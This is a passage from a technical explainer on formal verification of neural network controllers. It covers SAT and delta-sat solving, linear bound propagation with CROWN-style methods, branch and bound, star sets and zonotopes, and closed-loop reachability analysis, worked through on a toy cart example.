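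The second half shows that a network can encode any puzzle of a type known as 3SAT. Such a puzzle has a list of clauses, each with three parts, such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Let the network's inputs stand for the letters, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − x computes "not x", and

1 − ReLU(1 − x_1 − x_2 − x_3)

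is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. Adding up these values for all the clauses gives the number of clauses only if every clause holds. It remains to rule out inputs such as 0.5. The expression

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1),

with a small positive ε, equals ε only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so the query can require that value for every input. A solver that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3SAT puzzle. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

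### Network size and difficulty

An NP-completeness result concerns the worst case, and a network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard a particular query will be. Tjeng and colleagues verified image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs, while Reluplex took hours on networks with 300. Better encodings explain part of the difference, but the queries also differed. Each image query allowed only slight changes to one picture, and within such a small range of inputs most neurons are either always active or always inactive. A controller has to be safe over a wide range of states, so more of its neurons can usually be either active or inactive, depending on the state.

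Small controllers can also be difficult to verify. The gliding drone's network has 11 hidden neurons. Kessler and colleagues used Marabou to check whether its command stays nearly constant when the state changes slightly, and most of the queries timed out for the largest changes they tried. They then trained a second network with the same layout to be less sensitive to small changes. Marabou finished all the corresponding queries for that network, so the difference must come from the weights.

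They also tried to prove that whenever the drone is more than a certain distance above its intended path, the network outputs a pitch-down command. The proof succeeded only for distances above 46 with the original network, and above 27 with the best retrained one. The horizontal positions in the training data ran from about 0.5 to 42, so they considered these guarantees useless in practice. The query covers every combination of inputs within the range of the training data, and some of those combinations may never occur in flight. The solver cannot exclude them because the query does not include the plant.

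### Several steps: one large formula or many small ones

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, compared two ways to include the plant. The first is the unrolled loop, written as one formula. To prove that the system reaches a goal within T steps, they ask for a run that doesn't:

- x_0 is in the set of starting states,
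- u_t = π(x_t) and x_(t+1) = f(x_t, u_t) for t = 0, …, T − 1,
- no state is in the goal.

If the solver returns "unsat", every run reaches the goal. The formula describes the discrete-time system exactly, so any solution is a real run that misses the goal.

The second way is recursive. The solver computes a rectangle that contains every state the system can be in after s steps, then uses it as the starting set for the next s steps. Each problem contains s copies of the network instead of T, and s was 1 or 2 in the experiments. For three steps of the cart, the unrolled formula has six neurons and 64 combinations of cases, whereas with recursion and s = 1 the solver handles three problems with four combinations each.

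For the cart, the recursion loses no precision, because the rectangles are the intervals [−0.5, 0.5], [−0.25, 0.25] and [−0.125, 0.125]. With two state variables, it usually loses some. If the true states lie on a diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the smallest rectangle around them is the whole unit square, including the corner (1, 0), which the system never reaches. The next step then starts from that corner as well. As with any over-approximation, a proof remains valid, but a reported violation may be spurious.

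Chang and colleagues tested both methods on two standard control exercises. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. For a network with a single hidden neuron, solving the unrolled formula took more than 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) at any horizon above 38 steps. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, it took longer than that for every controller at horizons above 10 steps. The recursive method handled 200 steps of MountainCar and 25 of CartPole, with larger networks.

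Unrolling the one-neuron network over 38 steps produces only 38 ReLUs, so the neurons can't account for all of the difficulty. The controller also chooses one of three actions at each step, which allows about 10^18 sequences of actions over 38 steps. Converting the network into an exactly equivalent decision tree, which removes the variables for the neurons, raised the unrolled method's limit on MountainCar from 38 to 64 steps and made the recursive method up to 21 times faster on that task.

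Unrolling is better suited to finding faults than to proving their absence, because a short run may be enough to reveal a fault. Wu and colleagues describe how researchers used Marabou to look for infinite loops in a robot's navigation. The researchers encoded k copies of the controller, with the robot's motion between them, and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops that gradient-based searches had missed, and such loops also occurred on the real robot.

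### Sigmoids, sines and products

The formulas so far use only linear real arithmetic, which allows a variable to be multiplied by a constant but not by another variable. It cannot express the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), both common in controllers, because no finite number of straight pieces exactly reproduces a curve. It can also fail to express the plant, even when the controller uses only ReLUs. For example, the pull of gravity on a pendulum depends on the sine of its angle.

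The satisfiability problem is undecidable when formulas can include sines, which means no algorithm can answer every query correctly, however long it runs. Since sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is an integer, these formulas can express problems about integers that no algorithm can solve in general.

Solvers can still answer some queries about networks with smooth activation functions. When Guidotti and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in their networks with sigmoids, MathSAT answered 7 of the 30 queries and cvc5 answered none. In all seven, the property let the outputs change by as much as 1, which is a large change for data scaled to a range 1 or 2 wide. Neither solver answered any query with tanh. Z3 and Yices do not support either function.

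Marabou handles sigmoid and tanh by enclosing each curve between straight lines. If the resulting linear problem has no solution, neither does the original. If it has a solution that does not lie on the actual curve, Marabou adds lines to exclude it and solves the problem again.

### What a "delta-sat" answer means

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, avoid undecidability by changing the question. The user chooses a small positive number δ, and the solver loosens every condition in the formula by that amount. An equation g(x) = 0 becomes |g(x)| ≤ δ, and x' > 0.5 becomes x' > 0.5 − δ. The solver then gives one of two answers:

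- "unsat": the original formula has no solution;
- "delta-sat": the loosened formula has a solution.

If both statements are true, the solver may give either answer. All variables must have bounded ranges. Under these conditions the problem is decidable even with sines and exponentials, and it is NP-complete, like the ReLU problem. The solver dReal implements this approach.

An "unsat" answer is therefore a proof, but a "delta-sat" answer does not establish a counterexample. For example, the claim |x'| ≤ 0.5 is true because the cart can reach 0.5 but not pass it, yet the solver can still return "delta-sat" with δ = 0.001.

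| Claim | Status | Exact answer to the query | Permitted answers for δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|x'\| ≤ 0.6 | true with room to spare | unsat | unsat |
| \|x'\| ≤ 0.5 | true with no room | unsat | unsat or delta-sat |
| \|x'\| ≤ 0.499 | barely false | sat | delta-sat |

A user who receives "delta-sat" can't tell from the answer alone whether the claim is false or true by a very small margin. To find out, the user can simulate the system from the state that the solver found or repeat the query with a smaller δ, though a smaller δ would never force an "unsat" for |x'| ≤ 0.5.

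Gao and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a system is hardly safe in practice if a tiny disturbance would make it unsafe. Their argument is reasonable if δ corresponds to a real disturbance, such as a millimetre of position. But the solver also loosens the equations inside the network, and large weights can magnify these small errors before they reach the output. The loosened formula may then allow a run that no realistic disturbance of the plant would produce.

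The solver starts with a box that contains all allowed values of the variables and cuts away parts where some condition can't hold. When it can't cut any further, it splits the box in two and repeats the process on each half. If no boxes remain, the answer is "unsat". If a box remains in which every condition holds to within δ, the answer is "delta-sat". Halving the range of every variable once produces 2^n boxes for n variables, so the method is poorly suited to networks with many neurons unless the cutting removes most of the boxes early.

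### Differential equations

dReal's approach extends to plants that move continuously. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013), in *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs*, treat the solution of a differential equation as one more function in the formula. It links the starting state, the elapsed time and the final state, and the solver narrows the range of each using the ranges of the others. The user doesn't need a formula for the solution, since the solver computes guaranteed bounds on it numerically. A formula can also require a condition to hold at every moment of an interval. In 2013 dReal solved benchmarks with several hundred nonlinear differential equations, taken from systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching. These results don't show how it would perform with a large neural network in the loop.

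Marabou cannot express differential equations. Each of its variables stands for one number, and each constraint relates finitely many variables. A differential equation constrains the state at every instant between two readings, which would require infinitely many variables. The user therefore has to replace the equation with a relation between the state at one reading and the state at the next.

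For a linear plant this relation is itself linear. If the plant is ẋ = −x + u and the controller holds u for half a second, the next state is

x' = e^(−0.5)·x + (1 − e^(−0.5))·u ≈ 0.607x + 0.393u,

which Marabou accepts once the user has rounded the constants, though like any discrete-time version it leaves out the motion between readings. For a nonlinear plant there is usually no such formula, and the user has to approximate the motion. Unless the approximation comes with a guaranteed bound on its error and the query includes that bound, an "unsat" answer proves nothing about the original plant.

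## How do dedicated neural network verifiers gain their speed?

Dedicated network verifiers avoid much of the case-by-case search that slows satisfiability solvers. They first compute a range that must contain the network's output, which takes about as much work as running the network a few times. They split the problem into cases only if this range is too wide to settle the property.

### Plain intervals

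The simplest way to compute such a range is interval arithmetic, which gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit. For the cart, x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x) each lie in [0, 1]. Their difference, the command u, lies in [−1, 1]. The next state is x' = x + 0.5u, so

x' lies in [−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5].

The true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. The computed interval is three times as wide because it combines the largest position, 1, with the largest command, which the controller gives only when the position is −1. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives a simpler example: for x in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2, 2], although x − x is always 0. Intervals don't record that two numbers depend on the same input. In a network, almost all the numbers share inputs, because each neuron usually takes in every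 output of the previous layer.

### Straight lines instead of intervals

Linear bound propagation keeps track of this dependence by bounding each quantity with linear formulas in x. The difficulty is the ReLU, which has a kink at zero. If the input p to a ReLU is never negative, or never positive, the ReLU is linear over the whole range and needs no approximation. Otherwise the neuron is called unstable. Suppose p lies between l and h, with l negative and h positive. The ReLU's output q then lies between two lines:

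q ≤ h(p − l)/(h − l) and q ≥ αp.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Both of the cart's neurons have l = −1 and h = 1, so the upper line is q ≤ 0.5(p + 1). To find an upper bound on the next state, the verifier works backwards from

x' = x + 0.5q_1 − 0.5q_2.

A larger q_1 increases x', so q_1 needs its upper line, with p_1 = −x. A larger q_2 reduces x', so q_2 needs its lower line, with p_2 = x:

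q_1 ≤ 0.5(1 − x) and q_2 ≥ αx.

Substituting both gives

x' ≤ x + 0.25(1 − x) − 0.5αx = 0.25 + (0.75 − 0.5α)x.

The factor in front of x is positive for every permitted α, so the right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. By symmetry, x' is at least −(1 − 0.5α).

| Method | Upper bound on x' as a formula | Resulting bound on \|x'\| | Verdict on \|x'\| ≤ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
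| Intervals | none | 1.5 | unknown |
| Lines with α = 0 | 0.25 + 0.75x | 1.0 | unknown |
| Lines with α = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5x | 0.75 | unknown |
| Lines with α = 1 | 0.25 + 0.25x | 0.5 | verified |

All four bounds are correct, and the last is exact. Proving |x'| ≤ 0.6 requires a slope of at least 0.8, so two sound verifiers that differ only in this slope can return different verdicts on the same controller.

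### Finding good slopes

A slope of 1 isn't always best. Suppose the property limits the command u = q_1 − q_2 instead of the next state. The same lines give

u ≤ 0.5(1 − x) − αx,

which is largest at x = −1, where it equals 1 + α. Now α = 0 gives the exact answer, 1, while α = 1 gives 2. The best slope depends on the property, so no fixed rule can be right every time.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for the verifier to search for good slopes, now known as α-CROWN. It builds on CROWN, which propagates linear bounds backwards. The verifier starts with slopes from a quick rule and improves them by gradient descent, which is also used to train networks. It calculates how a small change in each slope would change the bound, then adjusts all the slopes in the direction that tightens it. For the cart's next state, each increase of 0.1 in α lowers the bound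 by 0.05, until α reaches 1. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early can leave a true property unproved but can't produce a false proof.

With the best slopes, the method finds the same output bound as linear programming if both use the same limits l and h for the hidden neurons. In deeper networks it can find a tighter bound, because the slopes in early layers affect the limits for later neurons, and narrower limits bring the two lines closer to the ReLU. In linear programming, l and h must stay fixed, because the problem would no longer be linear if they could vary.

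### Splitting the inputs

If the best available bounds are still too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound. It splits the problem into parts, bounds each part separately, and splits undecided parts again. The property holds if it holds on every part, and a single counterexample disproves it.

The cart's starting interval shows how the quality of the bounds affects the number of parts. On a part [a, b] to the right of zero, the command lies between −b and −a, so interval arithmetic gives x' ≤ b − 0.5a. To prove x' ≤ 0.6 on the right-hand side, a verifier that keeps halving undecided parts ends up with four:

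| Part | Upper bound on x' from intervals |
|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | 0.5 |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.5 |
| [0.75, 0.875] | 0.5 |
| [0.875, 1] | 0.5625 |

The left-hand side needs another four parts. With linear bounds, one part on each side is enough, because neither neuron is unstable there and the formula is exactly x' = 0.5x.

A verifier that splits the inputs can still be incomplete. For example, the claim |x'| ≤ 0.5 is true, but interval arithmetic can never prove it by splitting, because its bound for the last part [a, 1] is 1 − 0.5a, which is above 0.5 for every a below 1.

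The number of inputs also affects how long splitting takes. Halving every input once gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, and 2^3072 for a small colour image. A verifier can split only the inputs that matter most, but the running time still tends to grow exponentially with the number of those inputs. Most controllers have only a few inputs, so this kind of splitting suits them much better than image classifiers.

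A verifier can also discard inputs for which its current bound already proves the property. With α = 0, the cart's bound 0.25 + 0.75x exceeds 0.6 only if x is above 0.467, so the rest of the interval needs no further work. On [0.467, 1] neither neuron is unstable, and the next pass gives x' = 0.5x, which completes the proof of the upper limit without a split. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, a method based on this idea. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the team states that the method can cut the running time by more than half when verifying Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a controlled system is stable.

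### Splitting the neurons

The verifier can split an unstable neuron into its active and inactive cases instead of splitting an input. In the earlier cart example with α fixed at 0, the bound on x' is 1.0, so the claim x' ≤ 0.6 is undecided. The verifier splits neuron 2, whose input is x.

In the active case, q_2 = x. The bound becomes x' ≤ 0.25 + 0.25x, which is at most 0.5, so this case is settled.

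In the inactive case, q_2 = 0, and the bound is x' ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x. Here x can't be positive, so the right-hand side should be at most 0.25. But plain bound propagation still maximizes it over the original box, [−1, 1], which gives 1.0 at x = 1, so the split doesn't help in this case.

With a single input, the verifier could simply shorten the interval. With two inputs, a condition such as x + y ≤ 0 cuts the box diagonally, and what remains is no longer a box. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include the condition in the bound itself. Since x ≤ 0 in the inactive case, the term −βx is never negative for any β ≥ 0. Adding it to the upper bound therefore keeps the bound valid:

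x' ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x − βx.

With β = 0 the bound is 1.0, as before. With β = 0.5 it is 0.5, which is enough for the proof. With β = 0.75 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.25, the correct value. The verifier tunes β by gradient descent along with the slopes α, and again any permitted value is safe.

Without these multipliers, the search can get stuck. Suppose the verifier has set both of the cart's neurons to inactive. Both can be inactive only at x = 0, but plain bound propagation substitutes q_1 = q_2 = 0 and gets x' = x, which can be as large as 1 on the original box. No neurons are left to split, so the case stays undecided. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound over neurons is incomplete for this reason, and their tool calls a linear programming solver when it gets stuck. With a multiplier of 1 on the condition x ≤ 0, the bound becomes x' ≤ x − x = 0, which settles the case.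 If a combination of cases is impossible for every input, the multipliers can lower the bound without limit, and the verifier discards the combination. Wang and colleagues proved that their method is complete for ReLU networks without linear programming.

The order in which a verifier splits neurons greatly affects how long verification takes. One common rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. Another computes the bounds for the most promising splits and picks the best. Wang and colleagues reduced their average time on one image classifier from 226 to 118 seconds by switching from the first rule to the second.

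### What the GPU contributes

Computing linear bounds consists mostly of multiplying matrices, just like running a network. Graphics processors (GPUs) are built for this and can handle many subproblems at once. Xu and colleagues processed 200 to 400 at a time. Linear programming solvers are much harder to run in parallel.

Wang and colleagues' results on the same image classifier show where the speed comes from:

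| Method | Average time per query | Average number of subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound with linear programming | 2,368 s | about 1,000 | 36% |
| β-CROWN on a GPU, with trial splits | 118 s | about 208,000 | 3% |

β-CROWN worked through about 200 times as many subproblems in a twentieth of the time. That is roughly 1,760 per second, against one every two seconds or so for the older method. The figures for the older method came from its own authors, so the hardware differed, but a gap this wide is unlikely to come from the hardware alone. The new method did not reduce the number of cases. It made each one so cheap that the number mattered much less.

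GPU memory limits the size of the network a verifier can handle. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), which studies splitting a network across several GPUs, calculates that the weights of a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes. A controller with a few hundred neurons is far below this limit, and a GPU speeds up its verification by letting the verifier examine many parts of the state space at the same time.

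Running time is still exponential in the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark drawn from six image classifiers trained to make their robustness provable. α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 queries about these networks undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

### Five designs

α,β-CROWN combines all of the methods above. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude points allowed by the straight-line bounds but not by the network. For smaller networks, it can compute tight bounds first and then pass the problem to a mixed-integer optimiser.

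NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from satisfiability solvers. Ordinary branch and bound does not reuse what it finds in one branch in another. NeuralSAT represents whether each neuron is active or inactive with a true-or-false variable. If its bounds show that no violation is possible when, for example, neuron 3 is active and neuron 7 is inactive, it records this as a rule. In other branches where neuron 3 is active, it can then set neuron 7 to active without testing the inactive case.

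Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network of two neurons,

a = ReLU(−0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1), b = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), y = −a + b − 1,

and the claim that y ≤ 0 for x_1 in [−1, 1] and x_2 in [−2, 2]. The initial bound, y ≤ 1, is too loose. NeuralSAT tries b's neuron as inactive and gets y ≤ −1, so any violation must have this neuron active. It records that rule and computes new bounds, which show that a is at least 0.5. The neuron for a must therefore be active too, without a second split. With both cases fixed, y = 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 − 3, which is never above −0.5, and the claim is proved.

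When the search makes no progress, NeuralSAT restarts it with different splits but keeps the rules it has learned. Duong and colleagues report that learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT verify 53 percent more problems on a hard benchmark. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a later extension that exploits the fact that many unstable neurons become stable once the verifier has split a few others.

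nnenum and NNV use star sets. A star set consists of a centre, a list of directions, and linear inequalities that limit how far the set extends along them. In an exact analysis, the tool cuts the set in two at every unstable neuron. For the cart this gives one set for x ≤ 0 and one for x ≥ 0, with x' = 0.5x in both. Each set remains linked to the inputs that produced it, so NNV can return all counterexamples to a false claim instead of just one. For |x'| ≤ 0.4, these are the starting states with |x| above 0.8.

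The number of sets can double with each unstable neuron, so both tools try over-approximations first. They can keep a single set, add the lines around each ReLU as inequalities, and find the limits by linear programming. For the cart, this gives the exact bound of 0.5. nnenum has several levels of approximation and runs on ordinary processors. NNV begins with simulations, then tries increasingly precise approximations, and uses exact analysis last. For large networks, NNV also offers a statistical method, but its guarantees are only probabilistic, so a positive result is not a proof.

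PyRAT relies mainly on zonotopes. A zonotope writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. For the cart, x = ε_0. Because the symbols are shared, x − x = ε_0 − ε_0 = 0, as it should be. The usual zonotope for an unstable ReLU fills the band between two parallel lines. With p between −1 and 1 these are 0.5p and 0.5p + 0.5, so

q = 0.5p + 0.25 + 0.25ε,

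with a new symbol ε for each neuron. Substituting this for both neurons gives

x' = 0.5ε_0 + 0.125ε_1 − 0.125ε_2,

so |x'| is at most 0.75. This is the same result as with α = 0.5, since the lower line has that slope, and it isn't enough to prove |x'| ≤ 0.6 without splitting. PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ReLU networks.

| Tool | How it encloses values | How it refines the result | Complete for |
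|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with tuned slopes | splits inputs or neurons | ReLU networks |
| NeuralSAT | linear bounds and linear programming | splits neurons and learns rules | ReLU networks |
| nnenum | star sets and zonotopes | cuts sets at unstable neurons | ReLU networks |
| NNV | star sets | switches to exact analysis | ReLU networks |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, among others | splits inputs or neurons | ReLU networks |

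α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT also accept smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, but they are not complete for them, because some gap between the straight lines and the curve remains after any finite number of splits. A property that holds with room to spare may still be provable, but one that only just holds may not be.

### The leading tools are becoming more alike

Kaulen and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best tools seemed to be converging on GPU-based linear bound propagation with branch and bound, even though the benchmarks were becoming more varied. Ladner and colleagues came to the same conclusion a year later. The 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, was a new tool from Stony Brook University, whose developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months. It combines bound propagation, tuned slopes, zonotopes, star sets and a GPU-based search.

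The results of SuperSimple, another newcomer, give an idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, but never splits the problem. It proved 544 properties in the regular track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Part of the gap is because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and entered fewer benchmarks.

Most new methods published in 2026 improve individual steps of branch and bound. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) proposes a new way to choose the next neuron to split. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses what the verifier learned from one query in related queries, which could help an engineer who checks many similar properties of the same controller. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) searches each path through the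 tree of subproblems for the point where the verdict changes. On 500 image classification problems, this method took 17 to 30 percent less time on average than two leading tools.

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) tightens the bounds by considering some neurons jointly. In the cart example, ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) always equals −x. Bounding the two neurons with separate lines loses this relationship, but a joint treatment could use it to get the exact answer without tuning any slopes.

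### What the tools give up

Like Reluplex, most tools in this family are vulnerable to floating-point rounding errors. PyRAT has a mode that removes this risk by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Lemesle and colleagues note that this mode works only on ordinary processors and that users can turn it off for a faster analysis.

Programming errors are another risk, because a proof that a method is sound does not cover mistakes in the code. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with hidden counterexamples, and the networks exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

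The input set is usually a box or several boxes, but this is changing with VNN-LIB 2.0. Every benchmark in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version in the new format, and Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the queries. PyRAT's team extended its zonotopes to handle relations between inputs, as well as queries with several networks.

Each tool also supports only certain operations, because every operation needs its own rule for computing bounds. α,β-CROWN has rules for many operations, including sine and cosine, while Bright, another entrant in 2026, accepts only ReLU networks with two types of layer.

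For a controller, the most important thing these verifiers leave out is time, which the user can add only by writing the plant as extra layers of the network. The cart calculations did this by treating x' = x + 0.5u as a final layer. If the verifier had bounded only the command u, the tightest possible bound would have been [−1, 1]. Combining that with x in [−1, 1] gives |x'| ≤ 1.5 again, because separate bounds lose the link between position and command.

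Two VNN-COMP benchmarks include a plant in this way. In cersyve, each network file contains the plant, the controller and the safety condition for a control task with two to six state variables. For LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark about a drone that moves in two dimensions, its creators, the α,β-CROWN team, trained a small ReLU network to imitate the drone's motion without sines and cosines. As with any approximated plant, the proof covers only the approximation unless its error has a guaranteed bound. *Closing the Loop* (2026) extends branch and bound based on linear bounds to closed loops with nonlinear plants.

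## How does reachability analysis check the controller together with the system it steers?

A reachability tool works like a simulator that moves a set of states forward instead of a single state. Because it alternates between the network and the plant, it can use the plant's differential equation directly and doesn't need a separate copy of the network for each control period.

### One control period

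Most closed-loop tools follow the same procedure, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, set out as an algorithm. At the start of a control period, the tool has a set X that contains every state the system can be in. It then

1. computes a set U that contains the network's command for every state in X;
2. follows the plant's differential equation through the period, starting from the states in X with the commands in U held constant;
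3. takes the set at the end of the period as the new X.

The cart's motion is simple enough to calculate by hand. With command u, a cart that starts at x is at x + tu after t seconds. The controller next reads its position after 0.5 seconds, when the cart is at x + 0.5u.

Most plants have no such formula, so the tool divides the period into short time steps and computes a set for each step that contains every state the system passes through during it. Together these sets form a flowpipe. If no part of the flowpipe touches the avoid set, the system is safe, including between readings. Each set covers a stretch of time, so it is larger than the set of states at any single instant. In the benchmark about a unicycle-like car, the car reaches its goal only at the last moment, so JuliaReach proves the property by evaluating the flowpipe at exactly 10 seconds instead of over the last time step,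 as Sasaki and colleagues report.

Kochdumper and colleagues handle the held command by treating it as an extra state variable that never changes during the period:

ẋ = f(x, u), u̇ = 0.

An ordinary reachability algorithm can then process the pair (x, u). Its starting set must contain (x, π(x)) for every x in X. Any other pair in that set describes a situation that can't occur, such as a cart on the right with a command meant for a cart on the left.

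### How a stable system appears to explode

The simplest starting set combines every state in X with every command in U. For the cart, that set includes impossible pairs such as x = 1, u = 1. The new set is therefore [−1.5, 1.5], the same loose interval that plain interval arithmetic gave.

In the next period the commands range over [−1.5, 1.5], and the set grows to [−2.25, 2.25]. Each period multiplies the bound by 1.5, so after ten periods the bound is about 58, while the real cart is within 0.001 of its target.

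This is called the dependency problem. A more precise analysis of the network can't solve it, because the interval [−1, 1] for the first command is already exact. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that early closed-loop methods often had large over-approximation errors.

Wang and colleagues tested a modern version of this approach, using α,β-CROWN to bound the commands and Flow*, an established tool for differential equations, to follow the plant. On 29 combinations of a benchmark and a controller, the pair proved no properties and disproved two. POLAR-Express, which tracks how commands depend on states, proved or disproved the property in all 29. On a cruise control benchmark, the pair returned "unknown" after half an hour, while POLAR-Express proved the property in less than three seconds. The team developed POLAR-Express themselves, but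 they also tuned the settings of the competing tools for each benchmark.

In discrete time, a user can keep track of how the command depends on the state by treating the plant as extra layers of the network. Li and colleagues describe how to repeat this over several periods with auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, using the box computed for each period as the starting set for the next. These boxes still discard the relationships between state variables.

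### What each kind of set retains

**Zonotopes.** The shared symbols of a zonotope keep the link between state and command. For the cart, with x = ε_0 and the usual zonotope for each ReLU, the command is

u = −ε_0 + 0.25ε_1 − 0.25ε_2.

The first term represents the controller pushing against the displacement, and the other two account for the approximation of the ReLUs. This link between command and displacement lowered the bound on |x'| to 0.75 in the earlier PyRAT example. Each further period multiplies the bound by 0.75 again. By itself, this zonotope puts the command in [−1.5, 1.5], which is wider than the exact interval, but it works far better in the loop because it retains the term −ε_0.

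*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) develops this idea for long chains of interacting components. Its symbolic zonotopes keep linear dependencies, and its polynotopes also keep polynomial ones.

**Polynomial zonotopes.** These allow powers and products of the symbols, such as ε_0² or ε_0ε_1, so they can describe curved sets. CORA uses them for both the network and the plant. It can replace each unstable ReLU with a parabola, which for inputs p between −1 and 1 is

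0.25p² + 0.5p + 0.25.

This parabola is never below the ReLU and at most 0.25 above it. Shifting it down by half that amount gives

q = 0.25p² + 0.5p + 0.125 + 0.125ε,

with an error term half as large as the zonotope's. The cart's command is the difference between two such neurons, with inputs −x and x. Their squared terms are equal and cancel, which leaves u = −ε_0 + 0.125ε_1 − 0.125ε_2 and a bound of 0.625 on |x'|.

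| Method | Bound on \|x\| after one period | After ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 1.5 | 58 |
| Zonotopes | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Polynomial zonotopes | 0.625 | 0.009 |
| True set | 0.5 | 0.001 |

The calculations for both kinds of zonotope keep every symbol. A real tool can't do this for long, because each unstable neuron adds a symbol every period, and squaring multiplies the number of terms. CORA therefore merges terms from time to time, which loses some of the dependence.

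**Taylor models.** A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that covers the polynomial's error. Tools such as POLAR-Express write the polynomial in terms of the starting state x_0. With the same parabola for each ReLU, the cart's position after one period is

x_1 = 0.5x_0 + [−0.125, 0.125].

The analysis encloses the set of reachable states and also shows roughly where each starting state goes. For example, a cart that starts at 1 ends up between 0.375 and 0.625.

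The remainder is the weak point because it is an ordinary interval. Even if the tool could enclose the next command perfectly, as u = −x_1, it would compute x_2 = x_1 + 0.5(−x_1). The polynomial parts correctly combine to 0.25x_0, but the two remainders add up to [−0.1875, 0.1875]. The old error has grown by half, just as the separate intervals did. Kochdumper and colleagues identify this growth as the main weakness of Verisig 2.0 and of POLAR, the predecessor of POLAR-Express.

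POLAR-Express reduces the wrapping effect, the error that builds up when a tool repeatedly encloses a set in a box, by postponing the conversion of remainders into boxes. For example, rotating a square by 45 degrees eight times returns it to where it started. If the tool draws the smallest upright box around the result after each rotation, each box is about 1.41 times as wide as the last, and the final box is 16 times as wide as the original square. If the tool multiplies the eight rotation matrices first and draws a box only at the end, it gets the original square. POLAR-Express does the same with the linear steps inside the network.

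The choice of polynomial also matters, because the closest fit to an activation function doesn't always leave the smallest remainder. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two polynomials approximate the sigmoid with errors of about 0.0002. Once the uncertainty from the previous layer has passed through them, the one with the slightly smaller error leaves a remainder of nearly 0.05, while the other leaves 0.025. POLAR-Express therefore tries two kinds of polynomial and compares them after this step.

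### Why Taylor polynomials fail on wide sets

A Taylor polynomial matches a function closely around one point, while a reachability tool needs it to be accurate over a whole set. The function 1/(1 + 25x²) is perfectly smooth, and its Taylor series around zero is

1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ − …

At x = 1 the function's value is about 0.04, but the polynomial of degree 10 gives −9.4 million. Adding terms increases the error, because the series converges only for |x| below 0.2. The series for a sigmoid also converges only within a limited range, which narrows as the sigmoid gets steeper.

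*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, November 2026) replaced Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which spread their error over the whole range, and kept the rest of the analysis the same. On an oscillator with nonlinear damping, the Taylor version lost its enclosure at step 17 of 100 and returned "unknown", while the Chebyshev version completed all 100 steps and proved the property. Intervals did not prove any of the systems in that comparison safe, although simulations indicated that all of them were.

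The improvement was smaller when measured by the largest starting set each version could handle. With polynomials of degree 4, the Chebyshev version handled starting sets 25 to 67 percent wider for TORA with sigmoid and tanh controllers, 5 percent wider for a cruise controller, and no wider for a ReLU controller. The proofs cover a discrete-time version of each plant, so extending them to continuous motion would require further error bounds.

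### Splitting the starting set

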